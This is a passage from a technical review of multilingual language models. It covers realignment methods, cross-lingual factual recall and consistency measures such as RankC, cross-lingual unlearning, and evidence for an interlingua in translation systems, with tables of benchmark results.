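| mBERT | 44 | 31 | 48 | 10 |
| XLM-R base | 19 | 27 | 22 | 27 |

Realignment harmed more combinations than it helped in XLM-R. Question answering got worse in all eleven languages with mBERT and in ten with XLM-R. Bakos and colleagues suspect that realignment makes a model lose useful information in its lower layers. The results for mBERT fit this explanation, but freezing those layers did not reduce the number of harmed combinations in XLM-R. The models also differ in training data as well as size. mBERT and XLM-R base both have twelve layers, but XLM-R was trained on far more text and so may have had less to gain from realignment.

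Extra training can also improve transfer without an alignment objective. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R base on translated sentences with a sentence-level contrastive loss, a token-level contrastive loss, ordinary masked-word prediction, or a combination of these. They then froze the model and fitted linear probes on English. Masked-word prediction alone raised tagging accuracy in other languages by 6 to 10 points, compared with 1 to 4 points for the sentence-level loss alone.

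The sentence-level loss raised the probe's accuracy at sorting sentences by topic from 72% to between 82% and 87%. The test languages did not include English, so this gain may reflect better sentence vectors in general rather than closer alignment. Most of the gain disappeared when Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, which reached 88% without realignment.

They also compared the gradients of the two kinds of training. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights alters a loss fastest. The gradients for alignment and tagging were often nearly at right angles, so a step that improved alignment did little for tagging. The gradients for alignment and the topic task were somewhat closer in direction.

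### Realigning decoder models

Liu and Niehues alternated between task training and the contrastive loss, which they applied to a middle layer. One task was slot filling, where the model picks out details such as the time in a request to set an alarm. They fine-tuned on five languages and tested on 15 others. The average F1 score rose from 60.2 to 61.7 in Llama 3 8B and from 53.5 to 55.3 in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, the five test languages with alignment data gained 3.8 points and the other ten gained about 0.4. Languages in non-Latin scripts gained 0.5 on average, perhaps because poor tokenization makes their averaged sentence vectors less meaningful.

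Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, aligned router weights instead of hidden states. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The researchers averaged the weights the router assigned to the experts over each sentence, and penalised differences between the averages for an English sentence and its translation. They trained the comparison models on the same target-language text without the penalty.

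The router penalty raised average benchmark scores for 13 of 14 combinations of model and language, and the other was a tie. The mean gain was 0.9 points and the largest was 2.1. Thirteen gains and no losses are hard to attribute to chance. However, the penalty also gave the models information from English translations that the comparison models didn't get. Pairing each sentence with an unrelated English one would have been a better control. In the one model where it was tested, aligning averaged hidden states directly lowered the Hungarian score from 37.4 to 36.9, while the router penalty raised it to 38.1.

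Another approach changes the hidden states only while the model runs. *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention* (2024) uses a separate linear map for each language to move its hidden states towards English. Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, merge these maps into one. They subtract the identity matrix from each map to isolate the change it makes, discard the changes furthest from the average, and average the rest. The merged map can be used without identifying the input language.

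Across eight benchmarks, the average score was 48.9 with no intervention, 50.2 with separate maps and 51.8 with a merged map. Translating the input into English beat the merged map on four of the eight. The merged map cut both the distance between the English and Hindi centroids and the average distance between English and Hindi sentences by 54%. Much of this change may therefore be a shift of Hindi as a whole, which centring could also achieve.

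### What realignment costs

Liu and Niehues's method doubles the computation needed for training. When the task was to extract names from longer texts, it also lowered scores by a point in the languages used for fine-tuning. Training the alignment separately and merging it into a finished model takes less computation, but reduced Llama's gain in slot filling from 1.5 to 1.1 points.

Some answers should also differ between languages. A person who asks for the emergency number in Korean probably doesn't want "911". *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested four methods on Gemma 3 12B in six languages, using general-knowledge questions and questions about local customs that did not name a country. The middle-layer contrastive method raised general-knowledge accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 for training on translated instructions alone. All four methods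 lowered accuracy on the local questions. The largest loss, 3.4 points, came from a method that trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question.

The test treats a question in Spanish as a question about Spain, so some of the "wrong" answers may be correct for Mexico or Argentina. But the three methods that retrained the model also made it choose American or British answers more often, which the focus on Spain doesn't explain. Han and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding a vector for local context in a later layer, so realignment had not erased all of the model's local knowledge.

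Realignment can also make a model answer in the wrong language. *AlignX* (2025) reports that a contrastive loss mainly helped lower-resource languages but produced more output in the wrong language. A second training objective, which teaches the model to distinguish output languages, reduced the problem.

### Is alignment a cause of transfer or a symptom?

Gaschi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 between transfer and how often a word's nearest neighbour in either language was its translation. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that, for models that learn from examples in the prompt, alignment predicted transfer much better than linguistic similarity did. Alignment may cause transfer, or both may result from a model representing each language well.

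The most direct evidence that alignment plays a causal role in transfer comes from replacing a model's internal states. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but not in another language. Copying a state from the English run into the middle layers of the other run often corrected the answer, and did so more often than copying one from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter. However, they copied states from the end of the prompt, where the English run may already have worked out the answer, so the copied state could have supplied the answer as well as a better-aligned representation of the question. The gains from the router penalty and from realigning DistilmBERT in Arabic also favour a causal role.

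On the other hand, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that separately trained models had more similar representations when they predicted text better. The correlation between their average loss and their similarity, measured by CKA, was −0.43. Similar representations can therefore be a by-product of good models. Among the tasks Gaschi and colleagues tested, alignment correlated most strongly with transfer on natural language inference, yet realignment did not significantly improve transfer on that task.

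Gains in transfer also did not correspond to gains in alignment in the slot-filling experiment. In Llama, realignment raised the share of sentences matched with their translations from 39% to 73%, but transfer improved by only 1.5 points. In Qwen, transfer improved by 1.8 points although matching did not improve. The matching score is an average over all layers and language pairs, so it could fail to reflect closer alignment with English in the middle layers.

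Alignment probably contributes to transfer, especially where it starts out poor. But large increases in alignment have brought only small gains in transfer, so most of the correlation between the two probably comes from shared causes, such as the amount of training text and the similarity of the languages. A high alignment score therefore suggests that a model will transfer well, but it gives less reason to expect that raising the score will help.

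## Is a fact learned in one language available in another?

A fact learned in one language is often available in another, but not reliably. Even the best models of early 2025 failed to carry over about a third of the facts they could recall in the original language. This is hard to measure because a model can answer wrongly for reasons largely unrelated to whether it has stored the fact.

Most early studies used cloze probing. The researcher inserts a name into a template, as in "Paris is the capital of ___", and the model fills in the blank. The method needs no classifier, so it tests what the model itself predicts.

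### Three multilingual test sets

*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) has templates written in 23 languages. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021), known as mLAMA, uses machine translation to extend an English set to 53 languages. *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) contains newly collected facts about Arab, Asian, South American and Western countries.

mBERT fills each blank with a single token, but many names have several. Jiang and colleagues gave the model one blank, then two, and so on up to five or ten, and kept the answer with the highest confidence. The model was bad at choosing the number of blanks, and accuracy rose by 75% on average when the researchers supplied the right one.

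Kassner and colleagues instead had the model rank a list of candidates, made up of all the answers that occur with the same relation. A candidate with l tokens gets the average of their log probabilities:

score = (1/l) · Σ log p(token i)

For example, mBERT splits *Hambourg*, the French for "Hamburg", into two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, their geometric mean is √(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.32. Multiplying them would give 0.1, which would penalize names with more tokens.

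| | X-FACTR | mLAMA | DLAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 23 | 53 | 4 |
| Facts | Up to 1,000 for each of 46 relations | 37,498 in English, about 17,000 in the average language | 78,259 |
| Form of answer | Any words | Choice from a list | Choice from a list |
| mBERT in English | 14% | 35% | 30–36% |
| mBERT in other languages | Below 5% in some, such as Marathi and Yoruba | Less than 60% of the English score in 32 languages | Arabic 15%, Korean 23%, Spanish 30% |

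### Ungrammatical questions and Western facts

Inserting names into a fixed template often produces an ungrammatical sentence. The Russian for "was born" is *rodilsya* for a man and *rodilas* for a woman, so a masculine template is wrong for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. The answer must also be inflected, since "Moscow" is *Moskva* but "in Moscow" is *v Moskve*. A French template can't use the same word for "in" with every country, because it is *à* before Cyprus, *au* before Mexico and *en* before India.

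Word order also causes a problem when the blank comes before the verb. The Chinese version of "Tencent QQ is developed by ___" is roughly "Tencent QQ is by ___ developed". A decoder uses only the words before the blank, so its answer can't depend on whether the verb is "developed" or "bought". One solution is to insert each candidate and score the whole sentence.

A model can also give the right answer in the wrong language. Jiang and colleagues trained mBERT further on text that mixed Greek and English names. It then completed the Greek for "Category theory is part of" with the English word "mathematics". Its accuracy in Greek was 9.3% when only Greek answers counted and 18.4% when English ones counted as well.

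Bad grammar in the mLAMA templates seemed to have little effect on mBERT's accuracy. When native speakers corrected the templates in three languages, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 19.4% in German and from 5.4% to 6.2% in Hindi, and did not change in Japanese. Restricting the model to a list of candidate answers had a much larger effect, raising average accuracy on multi-token answers from 3% to 17%.

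Grammatical prompts made more difference for a later decoder, Llama 2 7B. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, replaced mLAMA's filled-in templates with machine translations of whole sentences. The share of cases in which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian and from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech. It rose by about four points in Ukrainian and did not improve in Croatian.

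Some of the gain in Slavic languages may be an artefact. The researchers accepted the right answer in its inflected form, while the wrong candidates seem to have come from Wikidata in their dictionary forms. After *v* ("in"), a model could then prefer the inflected *Moskve* on grammar alone. But Vietnamese and Indonesian, whose nouns have no case endings, also showed some of the largest gains, so this can't be the whole explanation.

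The choice of facts also introduces bias. Keleg and Magdy found that, for relations involving people and places, 21 Western countries accounted for 64% of the facts in LAMA (the English original of mLAMA) and 63% of those in X-FACTR. A model that knows more about France than about Egypt will therefore score well.

A test set in which one answer is very common can also make guessing look like knowledge. On questions about people's religion, mBERT scored 54.6% in Russian and 1.5% in English. "Christian" or "Muslim" would fit naturally in the English template, "is affiliated with the ___ religion", but the answer key mostly has "Christianity" and "Islam". "Islam" was the right answer to 53.7% of the English questions, so always choosing it would have scored about as well as mBERT did in Russian.

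However, Western bias does not fully explain why questions in English get the most correct answers. mBERT answered 21.2% of the questions about Arab countries correctly in English and 13.7% in Arabic. A model trained only on Arabic answered 33.6% of them correctly in Arabic.

### Accuracy and consistency

A model can be equally accurate in two languages without recalling the same facts in both. Jiang and colleagues found that half of the facts mBERT recalled in at least one language were recalled in only one. Even for English and Dutch, the most similar pair, only 34% of the facts it recalled in either language were recalled in both.

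This measure ignores shared mistakes, which may also indicate shared knowledge. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore compared how a model ranks all the candidates in two languages. Their measure, RankC, is still in use, for instance in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). For a question with N candidates, it is

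RankC = Σ w_j · P@j, where w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k)

P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The weights fall quickly as j grows, so agreement on the first choice matters most. The final score is the average over all questions.

Qi and colleagues give an example with three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks them Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The first choices match, the top two have one language in common, and the top three are the same, so P@j is 1, 0.5 and 1. Weighting these values by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a RankC of 0.88, although both first choices are wrong. If the model instead ranked them English, Italian, Russian when asked in Spanish, its first choice there would be right, but RankC would fall to 0.33.

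The average RankC over language pairs was 32% for XLM-R large and mT5 large, and 25% for BLOOM 3B. Random rankings would already score about 16% with ten candidates, roughly the number in this test, because the top j of two random rankings of N candidates have a share of j/N in common on average. Two languages that always agreed on the first choice would score at least 63%. Larger models were only slightly more consistent. RankC rose from 23.1% in the smallest BLOOM (560 million parameters) to 26.3% in one with 7.1 billion, while accuracy rose from 21.1% to 27.8%.

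The best predictor of consistency was how many subword tokens two languages share. Across 53 languages, token overlap had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.74 with RankC, depending on the model, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for common ancestry and 0.14 to 0.22 for similar syntax. Qi and colleagues suggest that facts pass between languages mainly through shared tokens. For example, when asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM 3B correctly gave London in Russian but gave Moscow in Ukrainian. The two languages are closely related, but the questions had few tokens in common.

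The correlation may partly reflect how the test works. If two languages spell "Apple" the same way, the model scores the same string in both, which makes the rankings more alike even if the model has learned nothing about the company. Shared names are also not enough to ensure transfer, which varied widely in Blum and colleagues' synthetic-fact experiments even though both languages used the same names.

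Qi and colleagues also tested whether editing a fact in one language changes it in others. They used English prompts to edit BLOOM 3B's weights so that it would predict "Microsoft" as Steve Jobs's employer. They compared the probabilities of "Microsoft" and "Apple", scaled to add up to 1. The share for "Microsoft" rose to 0.81 in English, 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, but only to 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek. Hungarian and Greek also had much lower RankC scores with English than Spanish and Vietnamese did, and five other edits showed the same pattern.

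But the unscaled probabilities show that the edit did not really teach the model a new fact. In English, the probability of the new answer, "Microsoft", fell from 2.2% to 0.6%, while that of "Apple" fell from 41% to 0.1%. The new answer became less probable in English in five of the six edits. The experiment is therefore better evidence that damage to a fact spreads between consistent languages than that new knowledge spreads.

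### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Consistent answers across languages don't prove that a model has transferred a fact from one to another. It may have read in every language that Paris is the capital of France, for example. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models on facts they had probably read in only one language. They took the facts from articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia in July 2023, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's films. They wrote 384 questions with Gemini's help, had people check them, and translated each into the other 11 languages.

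"Overall success" is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language tested. The "transfer score" is the same share, counted only among questions the model answers correctly in the source language. The last column shows the model's accuracy in the source language, which is overall success divided by the transfer score.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Accuracy in source language |
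|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |

The averages seem to include the source language, which always counts as a successful transfer. Without it, Gemini's transfer score would be about 62%. In the Qwen 2.5 series, transfer improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters. After that, a fivefold increase in size added only about seven points, and most of the gain in overall success came from recalling more facts in the source language.

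Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Indonesian is not related to the European languages in the test, but it uses the Latin alphabet and transferred about as well as they did. Gemini's lowest score was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese. Direction also mattered. Facts from Hindi transferred 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from other languages transferred into Hindi 59.6% of the time.

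The test's main weakness is assuming that if a language has no article on a subject, the model read nothing about that subject in that language. An English film site could easily mention Tobias Meister. Some correct answers may therefore rely on facts that the model read in both languages, which would make transfer rarer than the scores suggest.

The gap has persisted in newer models. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports significant gaps on ECLeKTic for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

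### Where does recall fail?

A model can fail to retrieve a fact, or retrieve it and fail to express it in the right language. Experiments with hints suggest that the fact is often stored in the model. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62% to 70%. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 76%. When they supplied the article's text in the source language, the score reached 96%, so the model had little trouble understanding one language and answering in another.

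In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for where factual recall fails inside Llama 3.2 3B. They tested the model on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, with prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is". It got 21.3% right. They then applied the logit lens to the wrong answers. In 21.7% of these, the right answer had appeared in English around layer 21 of 28 but never became the output. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer did not appear.

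To fix failures of expression, Lu and colleagues computed the average hidden state for prompts that ask for a translation and subtracted the average for prompts that ask for a fact. They added this difference to the last token's state at layer 21. In cases where the right English answer had appeared, this raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. A second vector, derived from prompts with worked examples, helped with the earlier step of recalling the fact. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

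These gains are good evidence that the model had stored many facts it failed to produce. The second vector may also have helped by indicating what kind of answer to give, since a sentence that begins "The main religion in Thailand is" can continue in many ways.

The proposed route through English is less certain. If the 39.6% and the error figures come from comparable data, the right English answer appeared first in only about half of the cases the model got right, and the model must have reached the other answers in a way the lens did not detect. Bayazit and colleagues found that the lens is also biased towards English.

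*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) places the main failure in the last layers, where the model switches to the output language. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, a model had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto". This finding may differ from that of Lu and colleagues because the two studies count different errors. Lu and colleagues included every wrong answer, even for facts that the model may not know in English, whereas a study of inconsistency looks at facts that the model gets right in at least one language.

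A third explanation, from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps*, is that the model's answers vary more in the target language. For example, a model might name the right actor 90% of the time in German but only 40% of the time in Hindi, with its wrong answers spread over many names. Its most common answer would still be right in both languages. This could also explain why mBERT's accuracy was 41.1% when Kassner and colleagues took the answer that most languages agreed on, compared with 35.0% in English alone.

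A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, because the model might produce the fact in response to a different prompt. If it still fails when given fluent wording, a list of candidates, repeated attempts and a hint, it probably doesn't have the fact in a usable form. A right answer can also be misleading, because some facts are easy to guess, such as the birthplace of a person with an Italian name. On a version of the English test without such facts, mBERT's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 25.7%.

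### Does removing a fact in one language remove it in others?

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget particular facts. If two languages rely on the same stored fact, removing it in one should remove it in the other. Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, using facts about fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. They translated the facts into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters.

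The study measured forgetting with a p-value and counted anything above 0.1 as success. It describes the test as comparing a model's answers before and after unlearning, but then a high value would mean that nothing had changed. Since the untouched models score almost zero, the comparison is presumably with a model that never learned the facts. Even then, a high value means only that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't prove that the fact is gone.

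Of the seven methods they tried on multilingual models, only their own, UNLEARN, reached the threshold across languages. It looks for the directions in the model's weights that encode the facts and removes them. These are its results for Aya 23:

| Facts removed in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.040 |
| Spanish | 0.192 | 0.272 | 0.178 | 0.001 |
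| Italian | 0.229 | 0.183 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| Hindi | 0.008 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.194 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.178 |

Forgetting spread among the three European languages but not between them and Hindi in its usual script. It spread more when Hindi was written in Latin letters, as one would expect if the model stores facts partly by script. Removing the facts in English also lowered Aya's general score in Hindi from 0.393 to 0.255, even though it did not fully remove the facts in Hindi.

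UNLEARN spread forgetting from English to Spanish in the same models where the other methods failed to, so their failures don't show that the models store facts separately for each language. A method may only teach a model not to give certain English answers, leaving the fact in place.

Lizzo and Heck also removed the facts in every language variant except the one they tested, and report that this always worked better than removing them in a single other language. But in Aya, the result for Spanish was 0.165, lower than the 0.248 from removing them only in English. For Hindi, the result was 0.201, but the training languages included Hindi in Latin letters, which alone had reached 0.178.

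Finally, Lizzo and Heck separated the weight directions that the languages share from those specific to each language. After the shared directions were removed, the models could no longer recall the facts in any language, while removing one language's own directions affected mainly that language. Lizzo and Heck see this as causal evidence for an interlingua. The result fits partial sharing better, because the models needed both sets of directions to answer, and a fact stored only in a language-neutral form would not depend on directions specific to Spanish. The models also seem to have been fine-tuned on the invented facts in several languages, so the experiment can't show whether a fact learned in only one language ends up in the shared directions.

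## Do translation models use an interlingua?

Translation models represent different languages in a partly shared way, but their representations still vary with the source and target languages, so they are not a full interlingua. The evidence for general language models, which learn to translate without being built for it, is newer and mostly indirect.

The idea of an interlingua appealed to researchers long before neural networks because it would save work. Translating directly takes a separate system for each ordered pair of languages, or n(n − 1) systems for n languages. With a common representation of meaning, n analysers and n generators are enough. In *462 Machine Translation Systems for Europe*, Koehn, Birch and Steinberger (2009) built a direct system for every ordered pair of 22 official EU languages. Translating through an interlingua would have needed only 44 components, but interlinguas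 proved very difficult to design by hand outside narrow subjects.

### One network for many language pairs

*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that learns its own representation. An encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation, and all languages share both. The only addition to an ordinary system is a marker at the start of the input that specifies the output language.

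The network could translate between languages that were never paired in its training data, which is called zero-shot translation. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from Portuguese into Spanish.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.6 |
| Trained on the two reverse directions as well | 24.8 |
| Two separate systems, translating through English | 30.9 |
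| Trained directly on Portuguese to Spanish | 31.5 |
| Second system, with a little direct training added | 31.8 |

Zero-shot translation worked, but not as well as translating through English. The gap was wider for unrelated languages. Zero-shot translation from Spanish into Japanese scored 9.1, while translation through English scored 18.0.

Training on the reverse directions added three points, even though neither direction involves reading Portuguese or writing Spanish. Johnson and colleagues believe that only a form of interlingua could explain this. A simpler explanation is that the first system could ignore the marker, because the input language always determined the output language. In the second system, English could be translated into either Spanish or Portuguese, so the network had to learn what the marker meant.

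Johnson and colleagues' other evidence is a plot of the model's context vectors, the weighted averages of encoder states that the decoder receives at each step. They took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean, and used the model to translate each version into the other two languages. The model had never trained on Japanese paired with Korean. They then reduced the 9,978 context vectors to three dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The vectors mostly clustered by sentence, whatever the source and target language. For example, one cluster held all the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere.

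The clusters are a reasonable sign of shared meaning, but the test is weak. It used only 74 sentences on different subjects, so a rough match in topic would be enough to produce the clusters.

### Where the representations differ

A second plot, from the system trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, looked less like an interlingua. Many of the zero-shot translations from Portuguese into Spanish formed a large region separate from the trained directions, and they tended to score lower. The further a zero-shot translation's vectors lay from those of a trained direction for the same sentence, the lower its BLEU score tended to be, with a correlation of −0.42. This moderate correlation would account for about 18% of the variation in scores.

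Multilingual systems also often write in the wrong language when they translate between languages that were not paired in training, as *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020) reports. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) gives an example of a system producing English when the marker specified German. In the twelve directions examined by *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024), all but 1.1% of the wrong-language outputs were in English or the source language.

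A system that translates into the wrong language may still have captured the meaning, since a good English translation of a French sentence requires understanding the French. But the error suggests that the system hasn't cleanly separated meaning from the choice of output language. If French appears in training only with English translations, a system can learn to produce English whenever the input is French, and the marker for German then has to override that association.

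Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, studied many more languages. Their 375-million-parameter network was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs between English and 102 other languages. They used SVCCA to compare the network's averaged states on nearly 3,000 sentences available in every language.

The languages' representations grouped by family, and within families by branch. Script mattered most in the token vectors and less towards the top of the encoder. Serbian and Croatian were each other's closest neighbours even in the token vectors, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Latin letters. When the target was English, the representations of the source languages became more alike higher in the encoder, but they were still far from perfectly aligned at the top.

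The result for English source sentences is harder to reconcile with an interlingua, which would represent a sentence the same way whatever the target language. The encoder's representations of the same English sentence differed by target language, and the differences grew in higher layers. A fixed offset for each target language can't explain this, because SVCCA subtracts the mean before comparing representations. The encoder must have processed the content differently depending on the target language, which may be useful. For example, translating "you" into French requires choosing between *tu* and *vous*, so it helps to detect signs of formality early.

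*Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (2024) goes further and concludes that the encoder moves a sentence into the target language's subspace without passing through a general cross-lingual state. That conclusion relies partly on plots of where the states lie, and such plots can't rule out a shared layout, as case (a) of the two-dimensional example illustrates.

Greater sharing seems to help zero-shot translation. *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tracked the distance between matching context vectors in English, German and French during training. The vectors moved closer together at first but then stalled. Further training with a loss that pulled them together made the representations less dependent on language and improved zero-shot translation.

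### Shared and separate parts

Translation systems with some language-specific parts have often done better than fully shared ones, although sharing the whole network might seem the best design if translation goes through an interlingua. In *Multilingual Machine Translation*, Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2020) trained a separate encoder and decoder for each of English, French, German and Spanish. These shared no parameters but were trained together in all twelve translation directions. The system beat a fully shared network in eleven of the twelve, by 0.4 BLEU on average.

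Using separate encoders and decoders is consistent with an interlingua, because the older interlingual systems also had separate analysers and generators. Each encoder had to work with all four decoders, which pushes the encoders towards a common output format. Escolano and colleagues then added Russian by training a new encoder and decoder to work with the existing English ones, which they froze. The Russian encoder and the Spanish decoder had never been trained together, but they scored 21.1 BLEU, so the decoder could use the new encoder's states. This is close to the strongest sense of sharing, in which states are interchangeable. A fully shared network trained on the same Russian–English data still did better on the new language pairs, scoring 23.1 from Russian into Spanish.

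Purason and Tättar (2022), in *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation With the Right Amount of Sharing*, tried designs between fully shared and fully language-specific models. They used three Germanic and three Romance languages, with zero to a million sentence pairs per translation direction.

| Design | BLEU, no direct data | BLEU, most data | BLEU, all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 33.6 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
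| Separate encoder and decoder for each language | 32.1 | 43.5 | 40.0 |
| The same, with the top four of six encoder layers shared | 34.7 | 43.4 | 40.9 |
| Separate parts for each language group, top four encoder layers shared by all | 35.0 | 43.3 | 41.1 |

The fully shared network had the fewest parameters, which may explain why it did worst where data was plentiful. Sharing the upper encoder layers raised the zero-shot score by 2.6 points with almost no loss elsewhere. Size can't explain this gain, because sharing layers makes a system smaller. The pattern is consistent with a network that first processes each language's own words and grammar and then encodes the result in a partly shared form.

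### Translation scores in general language models

Brinton and colleagues ask whether an interlingua arises in language models not designed for translation. They argue that if a model maps the source text into a common space and generates the target text from it, three things should follow. The model's performance in each language should predict how well it translates between them, the components it uses to translate should also serve tasks in a single language, and training on more text in a language where it performs poorly should improve translation even without translated examples.

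For the first prediction, they measured BLEU between 18 languages in Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. With l_S and l_T as a model's test scores in the source and target language, they fitted

BLEU = β_S · l_S + β_T · l_T + β_0

They then added an interaction term, β_ST · l_S · l_T, to see whether it improved the fit. The table shows how much of the variance in BLEU each version explains.

| Test in a single language | Llama | Llama, with interaction | Aya | Aya, with interaction |
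|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (GlobalMMLU) | 73.9% | 74.1% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Choosing grammatical sentences (MultiBLiMP) | 29.4% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 23.6% |
| Perplexity per token | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Exam scores predict translation quality well, and the interaction adds almost nothing. Perplexity, the most direct measure of how well a model predicts text, barely predicts translation quality, which seems to count against the hypothesis. But perplexity per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits each language, so it is a poor way to compare languages. The result for exam scores is weak evidence for an interlingua, because the scores largely follow the amount of training text in a language, and more text would improve translation with or without an interlingua.

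The interaction term is also a narrow test. It can show whether skill in the source language matters more when skill in the target language is high, but it can't represent a special connection between, say, Spanish and Portuguese. A broader analysis gives every language one effect as a source and another as a target:

BLEU ≈ μ + α_S + β_T

Across 24 languages, this explains 93% of the variance for Llama and 88% for Aya, so effects specific to a language pair can explain little of it.

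However, systems without any interlingua give much the same result. *EuroMatrix* (Koehn, 2007) lists BLEU scores for 110 older statistical systems, one for each ordered pair of 11 European languages. Each system picks translations from a table of phrases for its own language pair, so the systems share no representation of meaning. The additive formula still explains about 85% of the variance in their scores, and about as much for the 462 systems that Koehn and colleagues built later.

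The main reason is that some languages are harder to write than others. Across the 110 systems, translations into Finnish averaged 12.4 BLEU over all source languages, and those into French averaged 31.2. Finnish words have many forms, and BLEU counts a nearly correct form as wrong. Averages by source language varied less, from 19.1 for Finnish to 26.7 for Spanish. The variance of the averages was about five times as large across target languages as across source languages. Brinton and colleagues report ratios of 9.3 for Llama and 3.9 for Aya, and acknowledge that BLEU itself may be responsible.

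Additive scores are therefore compatible with an interlingua but very weak evidence for one. A model that translated everything through English should also produce them, since quality would then depend on one step from the source language into English and another from English into the target language.

### The same attention heads in 56 directions

To test the second prediction, Brinton and colleagues looked for the attention heads that matter most in translation between eight languages, which gives 56 directions. For a correct translation r, they measured how much more probable it became when the model read the right source sentence instead of an unrelated one:

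M = log p(r | right source) − log p(r | wrong source)

They then estimated each head's contribution to M from slopes, much as Brinkmann and colleagues did for autoencoder features.

Mostly the same heads mattered in every translation direction. The ten with the largest translation-specific effects in Llama were all in layers 13 and 14, and nine of them ranked in the top 30 for all 56 directions. Their effects also nearly always had the same sign. This is good evidence against a separate mechanism for each language pair. It is weaker evidence about what the heads carry, because the same head could pass on French content in a French form and Hindi content in a Hindi form.

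Brinton and colleagues tested whether the heads also serve other tasks by replacing the activity of the ten most helpful heads for each target language with its average. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they did this to random heads in the same layers. The models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in the exam questions also fell more than with random heads.

The heads were no more important for grammar than random heads. The models' preference for grammatical sentences fell by 0.092 in Llama, against 0.069 with random heads, and by 0.026 in Aya, against 0.045 with random heads. The heads also mattered far less for repeating a sentence in the same language than for translating it. The strongest head in Llama had an estimated effect of 0.14 in copying and 1.08 in translation. The heads look partly specialised for translation, with some use elsewhere, though the copying result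 isn't decisive because copying doesn't require understanding.

### Learning to translate from Xhosa text

To test the third prediction, Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and the smaller TinyAya 3B on 100 million tokens. They trained one version of each model on ordinary text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German, and the other on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations.

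| Model and direction | Before | Ordinary text | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Xhosa to English | 16.8 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| TinyAya, Xhosa to English | 23.5 | 26.6 | 27.8 |
| Llama, English to Xhosa | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
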